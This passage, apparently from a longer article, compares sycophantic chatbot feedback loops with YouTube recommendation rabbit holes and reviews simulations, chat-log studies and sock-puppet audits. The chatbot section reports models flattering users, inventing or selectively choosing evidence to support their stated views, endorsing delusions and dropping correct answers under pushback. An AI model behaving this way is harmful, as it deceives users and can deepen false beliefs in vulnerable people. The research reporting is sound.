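| Agrees at the second turn, after agreeing at the first | 50% | 73% |
| Agrees at both turns | 15% | 39% |

Training made agreement at the first turn 1.8 times as likely and two agreements in a row 2.6 times as likely. The model did this without planning ahead, because the reply that scores best at the first turn also sets up the second agreement. A long-horizon recommender, by contrast, gives up a click now to get more later.

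How often the base model agrees after a correction matters as much. If that rate stays at 30%, the trained model's overall rate of agreement rises from 54% at the first turn to 64% at the second. But a runner who has just read a correction might back down, and the correction might make the model more likely to keep disagreeing. If base agreement drops to 10% after a correction, the trained model's overall rate falls slightly, to 50%. Conversations then diverge, with the model agreeing 73% of the time where it agreed before and 23% where it didn't. This kind of compounding can lead some users far into a rabbit hole while the average conversation gets no worse.

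This is escalation only if the claims get bolder, and it was the runner who made them bolder. A different runner might have said thanks and closed the app.

The jump from 30% to 50% was an assumption, but there is some evidence of a similar effect in real conversations. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, analyzed the chat logs of 19 people who had shown delusional thinking while using chatbots. They labeled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, then estimated how much such a message raised the odds of another and how fast the effect wore off. A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot's replies, but the effect halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on its own later replies was weaker at first but took 2.5 turns to halve. Because the chatbots endorsed delusions often, this longer-lasting effect accumulated until it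 was the largest of all, on average about tripling the odds that the next reply would endorse one too.

The effect of chatbots on users was also positive, and a statistical model that left it out fit the logs much worse. But these estimates rely on the order of messages, so something unobserved, such as a worsening illness, could account for part of them. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) reports that longer runs of emotionally validating replies from a model were associated with weaker safety responses later in the conversation, with a correlation of about −0.33.

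### A perfectly rational user in a spiral

A *delusional spiral* is a long conversation in which a user and a chatbot strengthen a false belief turn by turn. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked whether this could happen even to someone who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*.

Their user is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

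1. The user voices an opinion, picking each answer with a probability equal to their current belief in it.
2. The chatbot looks up two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the right answer with probability 3/5.
3. The chatbot makes a claim about one of them.
4. The user updates their belief using Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

With probability $\pi$ (here a rate of sycophancy, not a set of reply probabilities), the chatbot makes whichever claim best supports the opinion the user just voiced, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise, it picks one of the two pieces of evidence at random and reports it truthfully. The user assumes the chatbot always does the latter. The chatbot isn't trying to lead the user to either answer, and its replies depend only on the current round.

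Each claim changes the user's odds by a factor of 1.5. One misleading claim therefore moves an undecided user to 60% belief in the wrong answer, and twelve more misleading claims than accurate ones move them past 99%. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral if the user passes 99% within 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations at each of eleven levels of sycophancy.

When the chatbot was never sycophantic ($\pi = 0$), spirals were very rare, and the parameters imply a rate below 1%. At $\pi = 0.1$ they were significantly more common. The rate kept rising with $\pi$, and at $\pi = 1$ half of all users ended up nearly certain of the wrong answer. The replies then contain no information about the world, and the opinion the chatbot starts to reinforce is a matter of chance.

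An undecided user drifts toward the truth on average at any $\pi$ below 1, because the truthful replies favor it and the sycophantic ones support both answers equally often. But a user who leans toward the wrong answer voices it more often, so the sycophantic replies support it more often. At $\pi = 0.5$, the average drift turns toward the wrong answer once the user's belief in it exceeds 60%, the level an undecided user reaches after a single misleading claim. If $\pi$ is below one sixth, even a user who is almost certain of the wrong answer tends to drift back toward the truth.

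The value of $\pi$ for real chatbots therefore matters, but nobody has measured it directly. Chandra and colleagues use 50–70% as an order-of-magnitude estimate, based on an earlier benchmark. However, *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports that models in that benchmark switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases. Neither figure measures exactly what $\pi$ represents in the model.

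False claims can mislead a user even without flattery, so Chandra and colleagues compared the flattering chatbot with one that made random claims. The random chatbot caused fewer spirals at every level above zero, because a random false claim is as likely to move a mistaken user toward the truth as further from it.

#### Truthful chatbots and warned users

Spirals can occur even when the chatbot never makes things up. Chandra and colleagues simulated a sycophant that could report only true evidence but could choose which piece to mention. Spirals became less common but remained significantly above the baseline, even at $\pi = 0.1$. Any one piece of evidence points to the wrong answer 40% of the time. With two to choose from, the chatbot can find at least one that does so 64% of the time ($1 - 0.6^2$). A user who keeps voicing the wrong answer therefore gets mostly misleading evidence, even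 though all of it is true.

The other remedy is to warn people. Chandra and colleagues told the user exactly how the chatbot chooses its replies, except for the value of $\pi$, which the user had to estimate from the conversation. This helped a great deal. A warned user facing a very sycophantic chatbot soon noticed the pattern, discounted its claims and stayed near 50%. The risk was greatest at intermediate levels of sycophancy, and the rate of spiraling was still significantly above the baseline for $\pi$ between 0.1 and 0.5. A chatbot that is honest half the time still provides useful information, so the user keeps listening to it and is sometimes misled by chance.

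Oddly, with both remedies in place, the truthful sycophant was more effective against a warned user than the one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selected facts are harder to recognize as flattery because they look much like the facts an impartial chatbot might report.

Their claim that the ideal user sets an upper limit on how well real people will resist is less convincing. The simulated user takes every claim at face value and has no other source of information. Real people can be stubborn, get bored or ask a doctor, and each of these could protect them better than perfect reasoning from the chatbot's claims alone. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* similarly notes that the model differs from real conditions and leaves open how often such spirals happen. The simulations do show that the spirals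 can happen without irrationality.

Batista and Griffiths reached a similar result in a different way. In their model, the chatbot produces examples that would be typical if the user's hypothesis were true. Each user becomes more certain, but the share of users holding each hypothesis stays the same on average, so a survey of the whole population would show no movement toward or away from the truth. They then asked 557 people to guess a rule about number sequences, "all even numbers", with help from a chatbot. Of those who got even-number sequences unrelated to their guesses, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those using the chatbot with its default behavior.

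*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) models the loop with a sharp threshold on the product of two quantities: how strongly the assistant echoes the user and how strongly the user responds to flattery. When the product is below a critical value, the user's skepticism brings them back to a stable view. Above that value, belief can sustain itself in either direction.

### The feed loop and the chat loop, part by part

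#### Fixed inventory and generated text

Batista and Griffiths treat writing new text as different in kind from selecting existing items, but how much the difference matters depends on the belief. In Chandra and colleagues' model, a chatbot restricted to true evidence could support the wrong answer 64% of the time when it had two pieces to choose from, and more than 99% of the time when it had ten. A catalog of millions of videos probably contains support for nearly any step in a popular conspiracy theory, so the ability to write new text adds little.

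The difference between feeds and chatbots is greater for beliefs that almost nobody shares. No one has made a video explaining that this runner's knee is healing because of a particular dream, so a feed could offer only loosely related material, some of which would contradict the runner's theory. A chatbot can generate an explanation that fits the theory exactly, or an equally specific correction. This ability removes a limit on escalation, but any tendency to escalate has to come from the scores or the context.

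#### Watch history, context and memory

A feed mostly records its user's actions, such as watching 40 running videos to the end. A chat model's context can also include the user's beliefs in their own words, such as "I think the pain means I'm getting stronger," along with the model's reply. Many chatbots also keep a memory, a summary of the user from earlier conversations, so some of this may remain when the user opens a new chat.

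In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 American students and asked several models for personal advice with and without this material. A memory profile raised agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, but did not change it significantly for GPT 5.1. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with a different measure and found that a matching user profile placed just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

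Some of this increase in agreement has little to do with information about the user. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, even a conversation with a different persona raised agreement, although long stretches of analytical text lowered it slightly. Jain and colleagues found that Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable after synthetic conversations not drawn from any participant. A friendly conversation seems to make some models more agreeable regardless of who it was with, an effect with no obvious equivalent in a watch history.

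Feeds and chatbots that learn from behavior share a limitation. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a system that sees only a person's choices may be unable to tell a real preference from a fixed bias. Suppose a stretch helps a runner's knee half the time, but the runner mistakes one failure in five for a success. The runner will act exactly like an unbiased person whose stretch works 60% of the time, and no amount of observation will distinguish them. This proof covers biases that stay constant. Confirmation bias grows with the strength of the belief, and the paper proves that a user with this bias can, with some positive probability, get stuck on the worse option forever. It also proves that an observer can detect the bias by deliberately arranging a run of failures. A chatbot can ask the user instead, a gentler option that most feeds lack.

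#### Many creators and one interlocutor

Ten videos promoting the same diet may come from ten people, so although they might have copied each other, the viewer has some reason to count the videos as more than one opinion. When a chatbot agrees ten times, the replies all come from one source that has read the user's view ten times. An ideal reasoner who knew this would give the later replies very little weight. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, the unwarned user spirals because they give every reply full weight.

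Creators in a feed disagree with one another and compete for attention. Even a narrow feed may include a running coach who thinks the others are reckless. A chatbot has no rivals inside the conversation, and Mehta and colleagues estimate that its earlier replies make similar ones more likely.

Millions of people also use the same model, so a bias it learned from raters can appear in all their conversations at once. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a loop in which language models learn from human preferences and also influence them, so later training data partly reflects earlier outputs. On this account, tailoring the model to each person only replaces one shared echo chamber with a small one for each user.

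#### The possibility of rebuttal

A video can't respond to what a viewer is thinking. Any rebuttal has to come from another creator, a comment under the video or someone in the room, and the ranking system strongly influences whether the viewer sees one from another creator. A chatbot can object immediately to the exact claim. A user can also ask it for the best argument against their own view, which takes less effort than finding one on a feed.

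A chatbot that objects at first may withdraw the objection when the user challenges it. When Sharma and colleagues told five assistants "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often abandoned correct answers, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Those models are long out of date, but the exchange shows how the two loops differ. A user who dislikes a chatbot's correction can argue and may get the chatbot to retract it, whereas a viewer who skips a dietitian's video doesn't change it for the next person.

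## Audits of feeds with automated accounts

To find out whether a real feed escalates, researchers have to use it and record what it recommends. The best-known attempt was an informal one by the communications researcher Zeynep Tufekci. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, she watched videos of Donald Trump's rallies on YouTube to check some quotations, and YouTube began recommending white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. She opened a second account, watched videos of Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders, and was soon recommended left-wing conspiracy theories, including the claim that the US government was behind the September 11 attacks. Videos about vegetarianism led to videos about veganism, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons.

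Tufekci (2018), in *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*, suggested that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century." She thought the cause was commercial, since Google earns more the longer people watch, and its algorithm seemed to have learned that people are drawn to content more extreme than what they started with. She also cited a Wall Street Journal investigation with the former YouTube engineer Guillaume Chaslot, which found that YouTube often recommended far-right or far-left videos to people who watched fairly mainstream news. Morris (2018), in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, called Tufekci's own test unscientific. Tufekci reported no counts and had no comparison account, so her essay is better read as a hypothesis.

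On January 25, 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, meaning those that come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those promoting fake miracle cures or a flat earth. Kelleher (2019) noted in *Up Next* that the announcement came a day after a BuzzFeed investigation of YouTube's recommendations. YouTube said the change would affect less than 1% of the videos on the site, which would stay online and might still be recommended to subscribers.

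YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate*, from June 2019, reported that the US watch time such videos got from recommendations had dropped by over 50%. In December, YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* put the average drop at 70%, counting only recommendations from channels the viewer didn't subscribe to. Both figures are YouTube's own, for content it classified itself. *Accounting for Personalization in Personalization Algorithms* (Schellingerhout, Beraldo and Marx, 2023) reports that outside researchers, including Chaslot, later checked the recommendations shown beside videos and largely confirmed the reduction. They also found that conspiracy videos were still more likely than other videos to lead to another conspiracy video.

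### How a sock-puppet audit works

In a *sock-puppet audit*, researchers run automated accounts that pose as users and record what the platform shows them. To test whether YouTube steers viewers of jogging videos toward ultramarathon videos, a team might open ten accounts and have each play 50 jogging videos. This stage, called training, gives each account a viewing history. Each account then plays another 20 videos by following a fixed rule, such as always choosing the top recommendation. The researchers label all the videos YouTube recommended, by hand or with software, and compare the results with those from accounts that had a different history or none.

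Automated accounts are useful because researchers know everything each account has done. If two accounts behave identically except for their history, and one is shown more ultramarathon videos, the history is very probably the reason. But an automated account has no beliefs to change, and it clicks on whatever its rule selects. An audit can therefore measure what a feed offers, but researchers need records of real viewers to find out which offers people accept.

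Audits are also awkward to run because platforms try to block automation. Schellingerhout and colleagues needed ten prepaid SIM cards to verify 20 Google accounts. Larger audits are often run without logging in, using either browser cookies to carry the history or no history at all.

### Accounts with no history

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ran one of the first large audits, without using trained accounts. They sorted 281 political channels into three groups. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consisted of academics and podcast hosts who discuss controversial subjects such as race and IQ. The "alt-lite" flirted with white supremacist ideas but denied holding them, and the "alt-right" promoted ideas such as a white ethnostate. They added 68 ordinary media channels for comparison and collected 72 million comments.

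They then followed commenters from year to year. Of the people who had commented only on the two milder groups in 2017, and whom the researchers could still track in 2018, about 12%, or more than 60,000 people, had begun commenting on alt-right videos. The rate for commenters on the media channels was less than half as high. Of the people who commented on alt-right videos in 2018, the researchers could trace about 40% to an earlier time when they had commented only on the milder groups.

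These figures are good evidence that many people moved from milder channels to more extreme ones, but they don't show how people got there. A commenter might have followed a recommendation, a link on another site, or a podcast host who invited an alt-right guest. The figures also count only movement toward the alt-right, not away from it.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected more than two million YouTube recommendations between May and July 2019 without logging in, and simulated a visitor who clicks on five of them at random. At the time, YouTube recommended whole channels as well as videos. Starting from the alt-lite, the visitor came across an alt-right channel about once in 25 tries when following channel recommendations, but only about once in 2,000 when following video recommendations, even though the simulation ignored the more than 75% of recommendations that led away from the channels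 under study. Recommendations on alt-right videos led to alt-lite videos 1.15% of the time, roughly nine times the rate in the other direction (0.13%).

Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev ran another audit without viewing histories at about the same time. According to Schellingerhout and colleagues, Ledwich and Zaitsev found that YouTube's video recommendations favored mainstream sources over extreme ones, contrary to the common assumption. The summary by Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022) in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* is less favorable to YouTube. They report that 16% of the recommendation paths in Ledwich and Zaitsev's data led from moderate to extreme channels, compared with about 5% in Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' data.

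Both descriptions can be accurate. If 16 paths in 100 lead to extreme channels and 30 lead back to mainstream ones, the recommender favors the mainstream overall but still directs some viewers to extreme channels. The two teams also used different lists of extreme channels, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

Haroon and colleagues have a more basic objection to both audits, which used accounts with no watch history. YouTube can base its recommendations to such an account on little except the video now playing. A feedback loop needs a watch history, which real viewers have. They therefore argue that these audits probably underestimate how often recommendations lead toward extremes.

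### Accounts trained on one kind of video

Haroon and colleagues trained 100,000 sock puppets, each on 100 videos from one of five political categories ranging from left to right. The puppets watched 30 seconds of each video and did not log in. Afterward, the researchers recorded each puppet's homepage and had it follow the top "up next" recommendation for up to 20 videos.

They scored each video by who shared it on Twitter. For everyone who tweeted a link to the video, they counted how many well-known liberal accounts ($L$) and conservative accounts ($C$) that person followed, and added up the counts:

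$$\text{slant} = \frac{C - L}{C + L}$$

The score runs from −1, where the sharers follow only liberals, to +1, where they follow only conservatives. Videos above 0.6 counted as "right" and those below −0.6 as "left."

Each homepage leaned the same way as the puppet's training videos but was much more mixed than its watch history. The median homepage slant was −0.25 for puppets trained on left videos, −0.04 for those trained on center videos and 0.29 for those trained on right videos.

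The researchers looked for two further effects on the "up next" trails. One was a growing share of videos from the puppet's own side. At the start of the trails, each of the five categories made up a fifth of the videos. After 20 steps, right-trained puppets saw 1.37 times as many right videos as at the start, or about 27% of the total, and left-trained puppets saw 1.32 times as many left videos.

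The other effect was escalation, the most important part of the claim. The average slant of right videos shown to right-trained puppets rose from 0.78 to 0.83 along the trail, and that of left videos shown to left-trained puppets went from −0.80 to −0.86. Puppets trained on the three middle categories showed no such change. Haroon and colleagues conclude that YouTube leads people who already watch slanted content to increasingly radical videos.

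The numbers are less dramatic than that wording suggests. A slant of 0.78 means that 89 of every 100 political accounts that a video's sharers follow are conservative, and 0.83 means about 91 or 92 are. The score measures how one-sided a video's audience is, not how extreme its content is. A moderate speech by a Republican senator would score close to 1 if only Republicans shared it. The audit therefore gives solid evidence that YouTube personalizes political recommendations, but weaker evidence of a radicalization pathway.

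Personalization can be much stronger for a narrower subject. In May 2021, Schellingerhout and colleagues assigned each of 20 new Google accounts one of four viewing patterns. Five accounts watched random videos unrelated to conspiracy theories, as a baseline, and five watched random conspiracy videos. The other ten began with five conspiracy videos and then looked for more in YouTube's recommendations, either beside the current video or on the homepage. Every account watched 15 videos. After each video, the researchers used a classifier to count the conspiracy videos among the top 20 homepage recommendations.

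Within four to six videos, all three conspiracy-watching groups were getting significantly more conspiracy recommendations than the baseline. Accounts that picked from the homepage got the most. After seven videos, conspiracy content filled 58% of their recommendations. Over the whole experiment, they received 6.3 times as much of it as the baseline accounts, compared with 3.8 times for accounts watching random conspiracy videos.

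When choosing from recommendations, these accounts picked whichever of the first 20 looked most like a conspiracy video, and other interests didn't dilute their viewing history. The experiment shows how quickly YouTube gives such a viewer more of the same, which is a rabbit hole in the mild sense. It didn't measure whether later conspiracy videos were more extreme than earlier ones.

*Modeling Rabbit-Holes on YouTube* (Le Merrer, Tredan and Yesilkanat, 2023) reports the same effect for children's videos. In early 2022, bots watched 20 videos from popular children's channels, and the share of children's videos on their welcome pages rose from about 6% to 58%, mostly within the first three videos. In a second test, bots started on various channels and let autoplay choose the next videos. Those that started on children's channels almost immediately stopped getting the generic recommendations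 shown to new visitors. After two videos, only about 45% of those that started on one alt-right channel had stopped getting them, a smaller share than among bots that started on random welcome-page videos. Le Merrer and colleagues suspect that YouTube avoids autoplaying extreme content, which would fit the 2019 policy.

A viewing history doesn't always matter this much. In *Auditing health-related recommendations in social media*, Lahsaini, Lechiakh and Maurer (2024) gave bots viewing histories of feminist, anti-feminist, medical or conspiracy content and had them watch videos about abortion. The histories made no substantial difference to the type of abortion video YouTube recommended, and about 4% of the prominent recommendations were misleading. But the bots only followed recommendations with "abortion" in the title, so the comparison left out much of what could have differed between them.

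### Getting a topic out of a feed

To test how hard it is to leave a rabbit hole, Schellingerhout and colleagues had their conspiracy-watching accounts watch 15 ordinary videos in a row. The share of conspiracy recommendations fell slowly and was still significantly above the baseline at most steps.

For *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) ran 140 automated accounts in August 2022. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, criticism of religion, the political left or the political right. The watched topic's share of homepage recommendations rose from between 2% and 11% to between 20% and 37%. Because the share never passed half, Liu and colleagues prefer the word "stain" to "bubble."

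Each account then tried one way of removing the topic from its recommendations and repeated it 40 times. Clicking "Not interested" on a recommended video cut the topic's share of the homepage by 88% on average. Deleting videos from the watch history cut it by 77%, "Don't recommend channel" by 49%, and watching politically neutral news by 38%. The topic's share did not decline significantly in a control group that only refreshed the page.

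"Don't recommend channel" almost eliminated blocked channels from the feed, but similar, unblocked channels remained. That makes it a poor substitute for "Not interested" for someone trying to avoid a whole subject. Yet in Liu and colleagues' survey of American adults who use YouTube, about 44% didn't know the "Not interested" button existed.

None of the methods significantly reduced how often the topic appeared in the recommendations beside a video. The researchers always collected these recommendations from the page of the same on-topic video, and a page showing an alt-right video will probably suggest related ones whatever the account's history.

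Haroon and colleagues built CenterTube, a tool that tries to reduce the slant of a user's homepage by playing extra videos in the background while the user is away. It uses reinforcement learning to choose whether the next video should be left, center or right, with a higher reward the closer the homepage's average slant is to zero. With 100 extra videos, the share of left videos on left-trained puppets' homepages fell from 51% to 37%. On right-trained puppets' homepages, the share of right videos only fell from 45% to 42%, while the share of left videos rose from 24% to 29%, partly replacing center videos. In that case, the tool balanced the average largely by adding partisan videos from the other side. If people react against opposing views, as some models of polarization assume, it is doubtful that this would moderate a real viewer.

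### Separating the algorithm from the user

Suppose a man watches mostly far-right videos, and an account trained on his history gets many far-right recommendations. The recommender may not be to blame, because he might watch even more far-right content if he chose every video himself. In that case, the recommender would be moderating what he watches, even though its suggestions look extreme to everyone else.

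Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, 2023) designed an experiment around this comparison. From the browsing records of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022, they took sequences of 120 YouTube videos from people who had watched at least 140. They then chose 125 sequences: 32 from people who watched almost entirely centrist content, and 93 from people with low, medium or high consumption of far-right videos. Only about 1% of the sequences were in the far-right category, so the researchers overrepresented it.

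For each sequence, they ran four bots logged in to Google accounts:

1. All four watched the person's first 60 videos, in order, for times proportional to how long the person had watched. YouTube therefore had the same information about each of them.
2. One bot, the control, went on to watch the person's next 60 videos.
3. The other three spent those 60 steps following rules. One always took the top "up next" video, one picked at random from the top 30 recommendations beside the video, and one picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage.

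The researchers then compared how partisan the 60 later videos were. With $y_{\text{user}}$ for the average score of the videos the real person chose and $y_{\text{rule}}$ for those a rule-following bot watched, they defined

$$\text{preference} = y_{\text{user}} - y_{\text{rule}}$$

Higher scores are further right. If the person's videos average 0.15 and the "up next" bot's average 0.05, the preference is 0.10, and following the recommendations would have led to less right-leaning videos. If the recommendations led people further right, the preference would be negative.

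For centrist viewers, the four bots differed little. For far-right viewers, all three rules led to less partisan videos than the person had actually watched, and the gap was larger when the history contained more far-right content. The homepage had the strongest moderating effect, followed by the "up next" video and then the rest of the sidebar. The gap didn't change meaningfully over the 60 steps, so the bots didn't move steadily toward more extreme videos. An experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results, as did one in which the bots subscribed to the person's three most-watched channels.

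Earlier research had found that people watch more partisan content after a burst of several far-right videos watched close together. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also examined whether this could be because the recommender overreacts to the burst. Bots that watched the same burst as a person and then followed recommendations generally ended up with milder videos than the person did. The burst seems to signal that the person's interests have changed, and they then seek out more partisan content than YouTube offers them.

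In a second experiment, bots watched videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar 30 to 40 videos after the switch, whether the bot had watched 30 or 120 videos from the far-right viewer's history. The homepage changed more slowly. Its recommendations were roughly neutral on average after 30 videos, but a few far-right ones still appeared after 90, and they were more persistent when the bot had watched more of the far-right viewer's history.

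This agrees better with Schellingerhout and colleagues' result than it first appears. They looked at the homepage and stopped after 15 ordinary videos, about half the number after which Hosseinmardi and colleagues saw the homepage average become neutral. Someone who watches two videos a day would take two weeks to reach that neutral point.

#### What the counterfactual leaves out

The experiment tests what happens when an existing viewer starts following recommendations, which is a narrower question than whether YouTube radicalizes people. The control bot replays what a person watched in 2021 and 2022, and that person had probably been using YouTube for years. If recommendations had gradually given them a taste for far-right videos before then, the experiment would count that taste as their own preference.

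The rule-following bots also choose videos differently from people. A far-right viewer who sees 15 homepage recommendations may pick the two most partisan ones, while the bot picks at random. So the feed can be mild on average and still keep supplying this viewer with extreme videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' result rules out the simplest version of Tufekci's claim for these viewers, in which someone who lets YouTube choose the videos ends up watching more extreme ones than they would choose themselves. It is less informative about what happens when a person chooses among the feed's recommendations.

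The researchers also list more practical limits. They ran the bots in early 2023, compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and used only desktop histories. They scored channels instead of individual videos, and left the 20% of videos without a score out of the main analysis. Only 17 of the sequences came from the heaviest far-right viewers, though these were all they had.

### Why the audits disagree

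The audits differ in almost every choice that could affect the answer.

| Audit | Recommendations collected | History given to the accounts | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues | May–July 2019 | None | Links to channels they had labeled by hand |
| Schellingerhout and colleagues | May 2021 | Up to 15 videos, mostly conspiracy content in three of four groups | Videos a classifier labeled as conspiracy content |
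| Haroon and colleagues | Published 2022 | 100 videos of one political slant | Politics of the people sharing a video on Twitter |
| Liu and colleagues | August 2022 | 40 videos on one topic | Channels they had labeled by hand |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues | Early 2023 | 60 videos from a real person's history | Partisanship of a channel, estimated from Reddit |

Watch history explains part of the disagreement. Accounts without one mostly get recommendations related to the current video, while accounts trained on a single subject get more of that subject. Few real people watch 100 right-wing videos and nothing else, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues object that some audits are based on far higher concentrations of extreme content than any real user consumes. Login status may matter too. In Hosseinmardi and colleagues' own trial runs, YouTube's recommendations resembled the watch history to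 a different degree for logged-in and logged-out accounts.

Tufekci described YouTube in 2016. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected their recommendations after the January 2019 announcement, and the later audits all describe the revised system, so they can't show that she was wrong about the earlier one. Hosseinmardi and colleagues point out that testing this would require rebuilding the old YouTube, which they believe is impossible. The comments that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues analyzed cover the earlier period, but they don't record what YouTube recommended.

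The audits' labels are less comparable than they appear. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reserved "alt-right" for the most extreme channels, yet the two people labeling channels initially agreed on only about 76% of them. Hosseinmardi and colleagues called a channel "far right" if it was more than two standard deviations to the right of the average, which could include a popular conservative talk show that no one would call white supremacist. Haroon and colleagues scored individual videos because videos from the same channel vary so much. Their method placed some CNN videos on the right, although earlier audits had labeled the whole channel as left. A team looking for white nationalism and a team looking for one-sided audiences may report different trends from the same recommendations.

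Another reason is that most of these bots accept every recommendation, which can skew the results in either direction. It can make the feed look more dangerous for centrist viewers than it is, as in the amplification paradox. But a bot with a far-right history accepts the mild videos that the real viewer would skip, so it drifts toward the center.

Haroon and colleagues found that the share of right videos rose in one test and fell in another. When trails began with an even mix of videos, the share shown to right-trained puppets rose from 20% to 27%. In a later test, every trail began with a right video, and the share fell to about 66% of recommendations after 20 steps. Reported alone, the first test would suggest growing bias and the second would suggest moderation.

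Le Merrer and colleagues' mathematical model shows how a viewer who accepts every recommendation can fall into a rabbit hole even when the recommender favors no type of video. The model has two types of video, and the recommender offers them in the same proportions as in the last ten videos the person watched. If three of the ten were conspiracy videos, the next one has a 30% chance of being another. The person watches whatever is recommended. Chance variations accumulate until the last ten videos are all of one type, after which the other type is never recommended again. This eventually happens to everyone in the model. A person who even occasionally skipped a recommendation and searched for something else could get out again.

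## Browsing records and experiments with real feed users

The audits don't show which recommendations people accept or whether their opinions change as a result. To find out, researchers have recorded what real people watched and run experiments that randomly assigned changes to people's feeds.

### How viewers reach far-right videos

Before they built their counterfactual bots, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues studied browsing records from Nielsen, an audience-measurement company, in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020). The records cover the desktop browsing of a representative panel of Americans from January 2016 to December 2019, including 309,813 people who opened YouTube at least once. Because most of this period came before YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019, these records, unlike the later audits, cover the system that Tufekci criticized.

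The researchers labeled 974 political channels as far left, left, center, right, far right or "anti-woke", a group defined by its opposition to progressive social movements. In an average month, about 335,000 Americans watched something from a far-right channel. People whose political viewing was mostly far-right made up only about 0.05% of the panel, and their number fell slightly after late 2016. But far-right channels' share of all YouTube watch time rose from 0.17% in 2016 to 0.30% in 2019. A small audience that watches more and more could result from a feedback loop that strengthens existing interests, or from far-right channels getting better at holding attention.

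Hosseinmardi and colleagues first looked for the recommender's influence by comparing what people watched on YouTube with what they read elsewhere. People who watched mostly far-right videos were about three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right news sites. This suggests that their tastes came from outside YouTube, although YouTube might have created those tastes in some of them.

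The researchers also checked which page people had visited just before each far-right video. It was another website 41% of the time, another YouTube video 36% of the time and the YouTube homepage 8% of the time. They concluded that people were about twice as likely to arrive from somewhere else as from a previous video. However, the homepage is also a list of recommendations, and counting it raises the recommender's possible share to about 44%. Arrivals from a previous video were no more common for far-right content than for mainstream left-leaning content, where they made up 40%.

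Far-right videos were not more common late in a viewing session or in longer sessions, as we would expect if recommendations pulled people toward the far right. In sessions of 20 or more videos, they appeared at a nearly constant rate, with slightly more near the start. This is good evidence that people did not typically drift from mild to far-right videos within a session. It is weaker evidence about slower changes, because 80% of sessions contained only one video. The test would miss a case where a video watched on Monday changed what the homepage offered on Thursday.

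The records also show people leaving the far right, which Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did not count in their comment data. From one month to the next, about 6% of mostly far-right viewers became mostly anti-woke viewers, while 2% of mostly anti-woke viewers moved the other way. Hosseinmardi and colleagues say this does not support the idea that anti-woke channels are a gateway to the far right. But the two groups differ in size, and if the anti-woke group was more than three times as large as the far-right group, more people moved toward the far right than away from it.

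### Who watches extremist channels

Nielsen's data did not include the recommendations that people ignored or the channels they subscribed to. Chen and colleagues collected information on both by having 1,181 Americans install a browser extension, which ran for a median of 133 days between July and December 2020. They recruited extra people who used YouTube heavily or had expressed strong racial or gender resentment, then weighted the results to resemble the US adult population.

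Chen and colleagues labeled channels using lists from academics, journalists and groups that monitor extremism. They describe the 322 "alternative" channels, which included Joe Rogan's and Candace Owens's, as trying to legitimize discredited views by presenting them as marginalized. The 290 "extremist" channels included former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke's.

Over the whole period, 15.4% of participants watched at least one video from an alternative channel and 6.1% watched at least one from an extremist channel. 0.6% of participants, the equivalent of about seven people in this sample, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels.

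People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85% of views of extremist videos. Among those who watched any extremist video, subscribers spent an average of 14.6 minutes a week watching them, and nonsubscribers about two seconds. Nearly half of visits to extremist videos came from outside YouTube, including 9% from alternative social media sites such as Gab and 4chan.

Many participants had taken a survey of their attitudes in late 2018. Higher hostile sexism scores in that survey predicted more time watching extremist videos two years later, even after the researchers accounted for racial resentment and demographic differences. Their model predicts five seconds a week for someone with the lowest score and 51 minutes for someone with the highest, with an uncertainty range of 7 minutes to almost six hours for the second figure. Viewing in 2020 can't have caused attitudes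 in 2018, but Chen and colleagues point out that some participants might have acquired those attitudes from YouTube before the survey.

The team then counted how often viewers met its four conditions for a rabbit hole. Each row of this table adds a condition to the ones above it.

| Condition | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
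| That channel was of a more extreme type than the current one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The viewer subscribed to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

The extension recorded about 1.1 million video views, so roughly 100 of them met all four conditions. Only 1.0% of participants reached an extremist channel this way.

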